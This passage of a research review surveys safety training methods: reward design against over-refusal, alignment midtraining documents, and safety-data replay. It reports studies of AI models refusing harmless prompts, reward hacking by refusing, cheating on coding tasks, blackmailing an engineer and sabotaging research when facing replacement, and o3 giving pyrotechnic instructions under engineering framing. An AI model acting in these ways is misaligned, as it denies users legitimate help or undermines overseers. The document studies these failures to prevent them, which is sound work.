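| Human safety data in SFT and the reward model | 0.7% | 24.7% |

Dropping the safety examples from SFT nearly doubled over-refusal, even though the RL prompts and reward stayed the same. The right mixture of harmful and harmless prompts for RL therefore depends on the model's earlier training. A developer who leaves safety examples out of SFT may need more harmless prompts in RL, or a stronger penalty for refusing them.

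The accuracy of the reward also mattered. As the grader grew, over-refusal fell while safety stayed about the same. With the smallest grader, the reward ranked a worse response above the best one in 33% of comparisons on harmless prompts but only 5% on prompts the model should refuse. With the largest grader, the error rates were 1.5% and 0.3%. Weak graders made most of their mistakes on harmless prompts, where the reward should have trained the model to comply.

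### When harmless prompts don't prevent collapse

In the same work, the first RL run for the comparison with human data produced a model that was perfectly safe on OpenAI's tests but refused every harmless prompt in them. The safety set included harmless prompts, so a lack of them can't have caused the refusals.

The problem came from the reward model's training data. Annotators had sampled four responses to each prompt from a model and rated them, but only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal among these responses as an example of a bad one. Across the whole set, good refusals outnumbered bad ones three to one. The reward model therefore scored refusals of harmless requests almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety comparisons ruined the run even though they made up only 1% of the reward model's training data.

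The researchers fixed this by replacing one of the weaker responses to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The corrected model no longer refused everything, but it still had the 24.7% over-refusal rate shown in the table.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same problem in models that had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward was based only on the form of the response and strongly favoured refusing, while another also compared the response with a reference answer. A stronger model judged how often each trained model exploited the reward, chiefly by refusing when it should have answered.

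With the first reward, this happened in 42.6% of responses from a 2-billion-parameter model and 18.3% from a 32-billion-parameter model. With the second, the rates were 25.5% and 11.9%. A bad reward did less damage to larger models, but the 32-billion-parameter model still gave a worse response than it had before RL on more than half of the prompts.

Adding ambiguous prompts raised the rate of needless refusals by three to six points under either reward, in the two smaller models Yao and colleagues tested this on. This seems to conflict with TARS, where ambiguous prompts reduced needless refusals. The different rewards probably explain the different results. On those prompts, TARS used a helpfulness reward that gave credit for good answers, while Yao and colleagues' simpler reward gave credit for refusing and their other reward relied on matching keywords. Ambiguous prompts help only if the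 reward distinguishes good answers from needless refusals.

### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

OpenAI later moved away from rewarding refusal as such. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method the company used for GPT-5. One model scores how well a response complies with the safety policy, $s$, and another scores how helpful it is, $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

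$$r=h\cdot s$$

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as clearly explaining why the model won't do something and what it can do instead. The table applies the formula to invented scores for the PIN request and compares the product with a simple average.

| Response | $h$ | $s$ | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scam message | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A one-line refusal | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
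| A refusal with advice on spotting such scams | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

With an average, the scam message earns nearly as much as the one-line refusal, and a small change in the weights combined with a slightly lower helpfulness score for the refusal would reverse their order. With the product, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a serious violation. The one-line refusal also earns far less than the refusal with advice, so training only on harmful prompts would still reward the model for doing more than refusing.

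Multiplying the two scores can still favor an unsafe response. An answer that fully helps the user but slightly breaks the policy might score 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety. Its reward of 0.7 would be higher than the 0.6 for the refusal with advice. Scores for minor violations therefore need careful calibration, especially on dual-use requests, where the same information could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

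The formula is the same for every prompt, so the developer doesn't have to label each one as something to refuse or answer. Such labels can make a model depend too heavily on wording. OpenAI's o3, which the company had trained to refuse, gave full instructions for igniting a pyrotechnic mixture when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when a user asked for the same details in more suspicious language.

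Yuan and colleagues compared the new method with refusal training on two models similar to o4-mini, using the same amount of safety training and the same other post-training data. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each. The new method was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. On malicious prompts, its safe responses scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with illegal acts, although its unsafe responses tended to be less harmful.

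Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared the models on another 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

This is strong evidence for the method as a whole, but not for multiplication in particular, because the SFT examples changed too. They taught the model to choose between a direct answer, a limited safe answer and a refusal with alternatives. Testing the formula would require training one model with the product of the two scores and another with their weighted sum, using the same SFT examples for both.

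### Replacing 5% of the training data

Fewer studies have examined the share of all RL prompts devoted to safety. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) reports an experiment in which OpenAI replaced 5% of a standard RL mixture with data that rewarded 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A model generated the conversations across 12 subject areas, each with its own marking criteria. They were hard cases in which a blanket refusal would usually be a poor answer, so the 5% is a share of alignment data rather than of harmful prompts.

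The baseline model started from the same point and trained with the same amount of compute, but only on the standard mixture. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, including tests of deception, cheating on coding tasks and medical safety. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant.

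In another run, Jagadeesh and colleagues limited the 5% to conversations about health to see how far the training generalised. That model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A run that left out all health and science conversations still improved on health evaluations.

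Another control shows that the gains depended on the reward, not just the prompts. Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations for the 5% but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. That model did not improve significantly over the baseline on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model trained with the trait reward improved significantly on seven.

The trait-trained model also refused more often, with its refusal rate rising from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations, from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations, and from 7% to 40% on a test of emotional reliance. But refusals don't explain most of the gains. On prompts that neither model refused, the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations. It also did better than the baseline on graduate-level science and software engineering, so replacing 5% of the data did not obviously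 reduce the model's ability.

Two further experiments tested whether the traits would last. In one, the researchers added a prompt telling the models to give bad medical advice. The baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt encouraging careful advice helped both models about equally, so trait training hadn't simply made the model ignore such instructions.

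In the other, they fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. The table gives the fall in each score.

| Evaluation | Model before RL | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The harmful training still worked on the subject it covered, but it spread much less to other subjects. However, the comparison model had been through no RL. The test with added prompts included a baseline with equal compute, but this test did not, so the resistance to harmful fine-tuning that Khursheed and colleagues cite could come from a long period of RL of any kind. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

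They also tested only a 5% share. Their results show that a small share can have broad effects when the reward is good, but not whether 1% would have been enough or 20% would have had a larger effect.

### Trading the ratio against the reward

In theory, a developer can compensate for too many harmful prompts by changing the reward. Take a group of requests that the model can't tell apart, a fraction $p$ of them harmful. Let $g_h$ be the extra reward for refusing a harmful one instead of answering it, and $g_b$ the extra reward for answering a harmless one instead of refusing it. Refusing the whole group earns more when

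$$p\,g_h \;>\; (1-p)\,g_b$$

If the group has two harmful requests for each harmless one and the rewards are equal, the model should refuse every request in the group. The developer can reach the break-even point by doubling either the number of harmless requests or $g_b$.

Some RL algorithms weaken this equivalence. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group. If a prompt has only two possible rewards, doubling the difference between them changes nothing, and the developer has to change the ratio instead. In a stress test consistent with this, Yao and colleagues gave a reward of 5 for one exact refusal sentence and −1 for everything else. Between 48% and 53% of responses exploited the reward under GRPO, compared with 67% to 68% under RLOO, which doesn't divide by the spread.

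Because all prompts share the same weights, training on harmful prompts can also change how a model responds to harmless ones. Kim and Kumar rewarded a model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning as long as its final answer was safe, and gave harmless prompts a separate helpfulness reward. In their first version, the reasoning on harmless prompts still became more harmful and the answers less helpful, because the helpfulness reward didn't fully counteract what the model learned from the other prompts. Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately, each on its own tokens, solved the problem.

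Changing the share of harmful prompts can't correct a judge that misses harm either. Lee and colleagues trained on harmful prompts with a reward equal to one minus the judge's estimated probability of harm, and penalised refusals on borderline and general prompts. With an added reward for helpfulness on those other prompts, the success rate of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 28.7% to at most 3.3%. But the judge, a commercial model called Jev, had rated 11.2% of the harmful responses in a human-labelled test set as safe with high confidence. With the same prompts, the Llama model produced more harmful responses of the kind the judge missed when Lee and colleagues rounded the judge's probabilities to pass or fail. Such responses became rarer in all 11 runs that used the unrounded probabilities.

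The kind of harmless prompt can matter more than the number. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracted the features of harmful prompts that seemed to trigger refusals and wrote harmless prompts containing them. In SFT, 248 of these prompts reduced over-refusal more than about 22,000 Alpaca examples. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) kept its harmful prompts fixed and added an equal number of harmless ones written in the style of jailbreaks. An 8-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on such harmless prompts fell from 74–84% to 30–51%, while the success rate of real jailbreaks rose by three to five percentage points. These results don't establish the right ratio for RL, but they suggest that developers should choose harmless prompts the model is likely to mistake for harmful ones.

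It therefore makes sense to get the reward right before adjusting the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard's hybrid reward avoided collapse without any harmless prompts, while OpenAI's faulty reward model caused a collapse even though harmless prompts were included. Once the reward reliably favours good answers over needless refusals, the ratio is useful for making a model more cautious or more permissive, as in TARS and OpenAI's sweep. No one has yet measured how far a better reward can make up for a worse ratio, or the reverse. An experiment could measure this by training one model with several ratios under each of several rewards and reporting the unsafe rate and over-refusal for every combination.

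## Experiments on values taught before supervised fine-tuning

No developer can write safety data for every situation a model will meet. Some developers therefore train the base model, before SFT, on documents about how an AI should behave and why. They hope the model will rely on these documents where later safety data has gaps. Otherwise it may rely on what it learned about AI in pretraining, much of it from science fiction.

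The test in which Claude 4 models blackmailed an engineer exposed a gap of this kind. In that test the model handles a company's email, but nearly all of Claude 4's safety data consisted of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible explanations: safety training accidentally rewarded blackmail, training on other tasks encouraged it, or safety training did not cover such cases. They think the lack of coverage is largely responsible, because it left the model to treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continue it.

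A related test, where the model can sabotage cancer research, gave some support to this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt called it something other than Claude. Safety training had apparently changed what the model expected of Claude more than what it expected of AIs in general. But the model still misbehaved fairly often when it was called Claude, so this can't be the whole explanation.

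### Documents about Claude's constitution

Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write documents that resemble pretraining data, such as blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers, all set in a world where Anthropic has published a constitution for its models. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, divided them into several thousand subtypes, and wrote several documents for each. A fresh copy of Claude then revised each one. The researchers asked for some documents to be neutral or critical, as real commentary would be. They trained the base model on this text, then ran SFT on ordinary chats.

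When Kutasov and colleagues turned the same documents into questions and answers, models learned the facts less well and made more things up. The researchers suggest that a base model already learns facts from documents, whereas chat data might teach it that the assistant invents things about itself.

The researchers also added fictional stories about AIs that behave well. In an early experiment, 14 million tokens of such stories significantly reduced misbehaviour, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 stories to the constitution documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. These stories describe the character's reasoning as well as its actions, but the researchers don't know whether including the reasoning matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would be enough.

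Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the rate was still falling as the dataset grew to 350 million tokens. But 19% is high for a behaviour that should never occur. SFT on responses written under an added instruction had brought a different Claude model down to about 3% on similar tests.

### Four starting models and the same safety RL

Kutasov and colleagues then tested whether the benefit would last through RL. They prepared four versions of a model from Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model class.

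| Constitution documents | SFT data |
|---|---|
| No | Generic chats and agent tasks, mainly maths, coding and other harmless uses, with a little safety data |
| Yes | The same generic data |
| Yes | High-quality responses focused on harmlessness |
| Yes | High-quality answers to questions about the model's values and beliefs |

All four went through RL on tasks that rewarded harmlessness. During the run, the researchers measured blackmail and similar behaviour, answers to questions about the constitution, and results on an automated assessment of a wider range of misbehaviour.

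On the constitution questions and the automated assessment, the documents and better SFT data improved every measure, and the improvement lasted through RL. The model without documents also became better aligned during RL but didn't catch up. Only the comparison between the two models with generic SFT isolates the effect of the documents, because the other two also had better SFT data.

This is evidence that safety RL doesn't make earlier teaching redundant. But every task rewarded harmlessness, which pushed all four models in the same direction, so the results don't show whether the teaching would survive RL for helpfulness alone. The same limitation weakens Kutasov and colleagues' argument about the cause of the blackmail. They take the fact that behaviour improved during RL, even in the model without documents, as evidence against the idea that training had encouraged blackmail. The improvement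 does count against the safety tasks as a cause, but the run couldn't show whether RL on coding or other agent tasks had encouraged it.

### Tool definitions in safety RL

If the problem is a gap in coverage, making the safety prompts more varied should help even without documents. Kutasov and colleagues tested this on an early version of Claude Sonnet 4 that had been through SFT but not RL. Their original RL tasks mostly paired a harmful request or jailbreak with a short system prompt or none. To some tasks, they added definitions of tools the model could call and a longer, more varied system prompt, which might describe a situation where helping would be acceptable. They left the user's message unchanged. For example, the PIN request might come with calendar search tools, which are irrelevant to writing a scam.

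Mixing in these tasks made the model improve faster on the tests for blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The effect seems to have been modest. The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* calls the reduction substantial, but the results section describes a small, significant improvement in how fast the model learned. The tools and the system prompts also changed together, so either could have caused the improvement. The tasks helped even though none of them required the model to use a tool or act on its own. A developer whose safety data is all plain chat could easily try this.

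### Adding documents during pretraining

Anthropic added its documents to a finished base model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to see whether starting earlier helps. Their test has 4,174 questions, each with an aligned option and a tempting misaligned one. In one question, the AI must choose whether to design its successor to follow the developer's goals or the AI's own. For 2,671 of the questions, they generated documents in which an AI faces a similar situation, chooses the aligned option and explains why. They generated none for the other 1,503.

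Adding these documents throughout pretraining cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on questions with matching documents and from 40% to 6% on the others, so the model hadn't just memorised answers. Removing nearly all discussion of AI from the training data only lowered the rate on the matched questions to 31%. Training on text about AIs behaving well seems to help more than removing text about AI.

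The researchers then trained every model with the same SFT and DPO, using data from Olmo 3. The table shows misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents.

| When the documents were added | Tokens of documents | Base model | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| In midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% |
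| In a short stage after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |

Later documents had a larger immediate effect, but more of it disappeared during post-training. Models kept 61% of their lead over the untreated model when the documents were added throughout, 28% when they were added in midtraining and 45% when they were added in the short final stage. With a system prompt that described the model as an AI assistant, these shares rose to 81%, 54% and 61%, though the ranking stayed the same.

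Documents added throughout may have had a more lasting effect because there were eleven times as many. The two later stages used the same documents, and adding them in the final stage gave the better result, within two points of the model that had documents throughout. This helps developers who can't afford to repeat pretraining.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, also found that starting earlier isn't always better. They began removing or rephrasing harmful text at the start of pretraining, or after 20% or 60% of it. Starting later often produced the most robust models, and the advantage was clearest after further fine-tuning on harmless data.

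Several things limit what we can conclude from Tice and colleagues' results. Their test has models choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well as an agent. They trained each model only once and didn't use RL. Average scores on seven ability benchmarks fell by two to four points. The released Olmo 3 7B model scored 15.2% on their test without these documents, so ordinary training can reach the same level, at least in a stronger model. Fiction added in midtraining, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, had much less effect than the documents resembling the test. Anthropic's stories did help, but on larger models and different tests.

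### Reasoning training without safety data

Anthropic's experiment left open whether early teaching survives later training that contains no safety data. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests this on a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy trained on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same amount of their documents about misbehaving AIs, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RL on maths, coding and reasoning.

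On the questions written by Tice and colleagues, the copies still differed in the expected order, though by less than in the original work. On more realistic chat tests, including one for deception, the copies trained on the two kinds of document mostly scored similarly, and both did as well as or better than the copy trained without documents. On agent tasks, which included secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding problems, the three copies didn't differ significantly on average. The exception was blackmail, where the copy trained on documents about well-behaved AIs behaved better.

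OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment failures of any kind may make a model more aware of them, so that it learns good behaviour faster in RL. The result seriously challenges the idea that descriptions of good AIs are enough, but it is less relevant to Anthropic's method, which trains first on documents that explain a set of principles, then on safety data that applies them.

### Explaining the reasons behind later examples

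The examples in SFT can fit several different values, and earlier documents might determine which one a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this with preferences about cheese. They midtrained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that attributed a preference for cream cheese over Brie to valuing affordability, and another on documents that attributed it to a liking for American things. Both copies then went through SFT on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art, clothes and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

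Li and colleagues then wrote a specification about self-preservation, which explained, for instance, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. They midtrained two larger models on 41 million tokens of documents about the specification, then used SFT on single questions and answers that followed it. In the test, the models played an email agent facing replacement, much as in Anthropic's blackmail test. The table shows how often they misbehaved.

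| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor specification SFT | 68% | 54% |
| SFT with reasoning, as in deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then SFT | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the SFT alone came close to this result. With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times less SFT data to reach the same rate. But on Qwen3-32B, SFT with reasoning caught up when the dataset was large enough, and both methods brought misbehaviour close to zero. For that model, the main benefit of midtraining may have been to reduce the SFT data needed, although a harder test could still reveal a difference.

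Models that learned only rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harm, like the constitution-trained models that excused a shiv as a small weapon. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases. Adding the reasons behind each rule to the documents reduced the rate to 2%, while adding more detailed rules of the same total length reduced it to 12%.

Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (June 2026) describes a similar attempt on Gemini 3 Flash. SFT on chats improved all the alignment tests. Midtraining improved most of them and often added to the benefit of SFT. However, the team spent many weeks without a positive result and frequently saw severe losses of ability. Their early midtrained models could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

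If documents change what later examples teach, using both should do more than add their separate effects together. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, checked this by repeating the cheese experiment on six models. Let $T$ be how strongly a model shows the intended value, with the first subscript showing whether it had the documents and the second whether it had the cheese SFT. The test is whether

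$$T_{11}-T_{01}-T_{10}+T_{00}>0$$

If a model starts at 20 and reaches 40 with documents alone and 30 with SFT alone, it should reach 50 with both if the two effects simply add up. Only a score above 50 shows that the documents changed what the SFT taught. Across the six models and two values, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five showed no clear effect. This interaction seems to be real but unreliable, at least in models of this size.

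### Safety reasoning in midtraining

In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put harmful requests and safe answers into midtraining. They started with 185,000 prompts, a quarter of them unsafe and the rest ordinary tasks. For each prompt, the base model wrote a document that set out the user's goal, the relevant knowledge, the possible consequences and the best way to respond. For the PIN request, the document might give theft as the consequence and an explanation of how banks really contact their customers as the best response. The model then wrote out its reasoning and an answer. A judge model filtered the results, leaving about 200 million tokens for training.

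The table shows the average success rate of harmful requests and jailbreaks on seven benchmarks, before and after SFT on general data with no safety examples.

| Model | Without midtraining | With midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.4% → 26.3% | 8.4% → 11.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.1% → 13.6% | 6.6% → 7.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4% → 11.6% | 4.9% → 5.1% |

The midtrained models lost very little safety, but their lead shrank because the other models became safer. Those models may have improved because the general SFT responses also included reasoning about consequences. RL gave a similar result. Zhao and colleagues ran GRPO on 5,000 prompts, once with safety prompts and rewards and once without. Removing both lowered the ordinary 4B model's final safety score by 13.2 points, but the midtrained model's by only 1.4. This is the best evidence that early safety training can survive later training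 for helpfulness, although the models are small and the runs short.

The content of the early data seems to matter. In the same experiments, a 4B model midtrained on the documents by Tice and colleagues had an attack success rate of 14.5% after general SFT, no better than the 13.6% without midtraining. Those documents are about an AI's own conduct, so they may do little to prepare a model for a user who wants help with a scam.

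Zhao and colleagues also tested the same reasoning data as SFT data and as midtraining data on the 4B base model. The attack success rate was 22.8% with the data in SFT, the same as with standard SFT, and 7.5% with the data in midtraining. Both runs trained the same base model on the same text, so the two stages can differ only in their training settings. For example, midtraining computes the loss on the prompts as well as the responses. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these settings, and a developer might be able to get the same benefit by changing how SFT runs.

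The share of unsafe prompts mattered here, as it does in RL. When all the prompts were unsafe, attack success fell to zero but over-refusal rose sharply. The best balance came when a quarter of the prompts were unsafe.

### Small conflicts in later training

Later training data usually contains mistakes, and Baines and colleagues tested how well midtraining withstands them. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens about one motive or the other. They then ran SFT on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

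When the two motives later conflicted, the model midtrained on the charter followed it 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when 164 of the SFT examples (2%) favoured the cheapest crew over the charter. A model midtrained on profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, but this fell to 46% when 2% of its SFT examples favoured the charter.

The midtraining was less fragile than the figure of 2% suggests. The other 8,028 examples fitted both motives equally well, so every example that could distinguish between them favoured the same one. The researchers' reproduction of the work by Li and colleagues is a fairer test, because the rest of the SFT data supported the specification. In that test, midtraining limited the damage from a few conflicting examples but did not prevent it. Misbehaviour in the midtrained Qwen2.5-32B rose from 6% with no conflicting examples to 31% when 2% conflicted, compared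 with 65% at the same share without midtraining. With 20% conflicting examples, the midtrained model was back at 67%, the rate before any of this training.

Asking the model about its values wouldn't have revealed the change. The charter model that had switched to choosing cheap crews described the charter correctly and endorsed it about as often as the charter model that still followed it.

Midtraining also helped less with behaviour that later examples didn't demonstrate. In another experiment, SFT covered five of the charter's seven clauses, and the other two appeared only in the midtraining documents. Models learned the five perfectly with or without midtraining. For the other two, midtraining raised correct choices from 19% to 53% on GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two clauses in general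 terms instead of giving worked examples.

SFT could even suppress what midtraining had taught. The researchers invented a dialect of Python and described eight of its rules in midtraining, then demonstrated only four in SFT. The rate at which GLM-4.5-Air followed the other four fell from 75% to 50% after 1,024 SFT examples.

RL also weakened the effect. In a Gemma model trained to answer without reasoning, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when followed by SFT, but by only 8 points when followed by RL. When allowed to reason, the model sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew.

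Baines and colleagues trained most versions only once, in artificial settings, and they acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods. But others have also found midtraining sensitive to its setup. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, 2026) used it to limit what a 120-billion-parameter model learned from flawed later data. The benefit didn't appear reliably in models of other sizes, and a simpler prompting method worked at least as well.

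### Whether early teaching can replace later safety data

The main effect of teaching values early is to make later safety data generalise better. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, training on documents alone left much of the misbehaviour in place, but a small amount of SFT was much more effective after it. Anthropic's four models also fit this pattern, because the documents and the safety RL each helped.

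The main evidence that teaching values before SFT can replace safety examples comes from Zhao and colleagues. Their midtrained 4B model, with no safety data afterwards, had an attack success rate of 7.6%, compared with 10.8% for an ordinary model whose SFT data was half safety examples. But their midtraining data contained tens of thousands of harmful prompts with safe answers. They moved safety data to an earlier stage and added more of it, so the result doesn't show that a model can do without safety examples.

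Jagadeesh and colleagues also achieved broad generalisation by adding a small amount of beneficial-trait data to RL, so early documents aren't the only way to get it. It makes sense for a developer with a fixed budget to correct conflicting examples in SFT and RL before writing millions of documents, because a few bad examples can undo much of what the documents teach. The documents are then most useful for situations that the later data can't cover, provided they include worked examples as well as principles.

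## Experiments on adding safety data during or after later stages

If later training, such as on maths or code, weakens a model's refusals, a developer can add safety data in two ways. Replay mixes safety examples into that training, so the model continues to train on refusals. Repair is a separate round of safety training afterwards.

Replay requires control over the later training, and the safety examples take up part of every run. Repair only requires a way to train the finished model, so someone who has downloaded another company's model can do it. It can also target failures found only in testing. However, it requires an extra training run, which can damage what the model has just learned.

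### How many examples replay needs

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) showed early on that a small amount of safety data can be enough. They fine-tuned LLaMA and Falcon models on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without the safety examples, 44 of 50 responses to malicious instructions were unsafe. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples (2–5% of the mixture) made the models much less harmful, with no clear loss on general benchmarks. With 2,000 safety examples, LLaMA 7B was needlessly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

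The phrasing of the safety examples also mattered. Models trained to refuse harmful requests phrased as questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse requests phrased as instructions. Bianchi and colleagues started from base models, which had no safety training to preserve, so they tested mixing in safety data rather than replay in the strict sense.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, used the same safety dataset to find out which examples protect best. They sorted the examples into four types, according to whether the request was harmful and whether the response refused it. In trials with 50 examples of a single type, refusals of harmful requests worked best. They then added such refusals, chosen evenly across categories of harm, to 20,000 Alpaca examples for training Llama 2 7B. The table shows how often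 jailbreaks from the SALAD-Bench benchmark succeeded. Without safety examples, the rate was about 58%.

| Safety examples added | Chosen at random | Refusals from every category |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Selection helped most at 100 to 150 examples. Even then, judging by the trend in the table, 150 selected examples did only about as well as 200 random ones would have. A developer with plenty of safety data could add more of it instead of selecting it, although over-refusal rose with the amount added and the safety gains were small beyond 500 examples. The paper's abstract mentions adding 0.05% safety data, but the smallest amount in its results, 50 examples, is 0.25% of the Alpaca data.

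### Replacing missing safety data

Companies that release a model's weights rarely release its safety data, so people who fine-tune the model usually can't replay that data. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had the model generate a substitute. They prompted it to write requests on safety topics, filtered out duplicates and irrelevant requests, and had it answer the rest. They then used a guard model to flag unsafe answers and replaced these with safe revisions. This data made up 10% of the examples in SFT on each of five tasks, including maths and medical questions.

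The table gives the average unsafe rate after SFT. AEGIS and BeaverTails are public safety datasets, mixed in at the same 10%.

| Model | No safety data | AEGIS | BeaverTails | GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.95% | 2.53% | 14.01% | 0.50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.28% | 3.62% | 31.60% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.41% | 11.78% | 42.21% | 10.70% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.54% | 12.81% | 43.42% | 13.68% |

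OLMo 2 is the only one of these models with public training data. Replaying its original safety data gave an unsafe rate of 0.60%, so the substitute data worked at least as well. Using BeaverTails made three of the four models far less safe than using no safety data. Fang and colleagues attribute this to noisy, poorly checked examples.

For Llama 3, most of the benefit came from revising the answers. As in context distillation without a filter, a model trained on its own answers also learns its mistakes. With unrevised answers, Llama 3's unsafe rate was 5.91%, barely better than with no safety data. Filtering the requests and discarding the unsafe answers lowered it to 4.99%, while revising the unsafe answers instead of discarding them lowered it to 0.58%. OLMo 2, which was safer to begin with, had an unsafe rate between 0.50% and 0.57% with every version of the data, so Llama 3 apparently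 needed new safety training as well as data that preserved its earlier training.

Adding more replay data didn't always make the model safer. After SFT on GSM8K, Llama 3's unsafe rate on WildJailbreak was 0.86% when the generated data made up 10% of the mixture and 8.07% when it made up 30%. Fang and colleagues suggest that too much added data blurs what the model has learned about safety. Revised answers may also have run short, because fewer than 10% of the generated answers were unsafe.

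The method usually lowered accuracy on the new task by less than a percentage point, but Mistral's score on WinoGrande, a test of working out what pronouns refer to, fell from 82.4% to 73.1%. Fang and colleagues measured harm and accuracy but not over-refusal.

### Teaching refusals or preserving old behaviour

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, separated the two effects of replay. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on code, German summaries and science questions in turn, adding the same 500 replay examples to each task's 5,000. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal and 150 paired a harmless one with an answer. The loss was

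$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}+a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}$ is the SFT loss on the replay examples. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}$ is the average squared difference between the original and current models' logits (the raw scores that are converted into token probabilities) on those examples. Setting $b=1$ and $a=0$ teaches the model the responses in the examples, while $b=0$ and $a=1$ preserves the original model's behaviour.

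On Mistral, training on the responses left the success rate of harmful requests an average of 51.1 percentage points below the original model's, but raised over-refusal on difficult OR-Bench prompts by 53.4 points. Matching the logits left the success rate 5.4 points below the original model's and over-refusal 5.1 points above it. The pattern was the same on Llama. Without replay, both models ended up less safe than the originals on average across the six possible task orders.

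Matching logits on harmful prompts is close to the remedy suggested by Luo and colleagues' bound on forgetting, and here it prevented most of the erosion. It suits a developer who is happy with the original model's behaviour and still has its weights. If the original model often complies with harmful requests, as Mistral did, the developer has to teach it new responses and watch for over-refusal. Scores on the new tasks won't reveal over-refusal, because they stayed similar even when it rose sharply.

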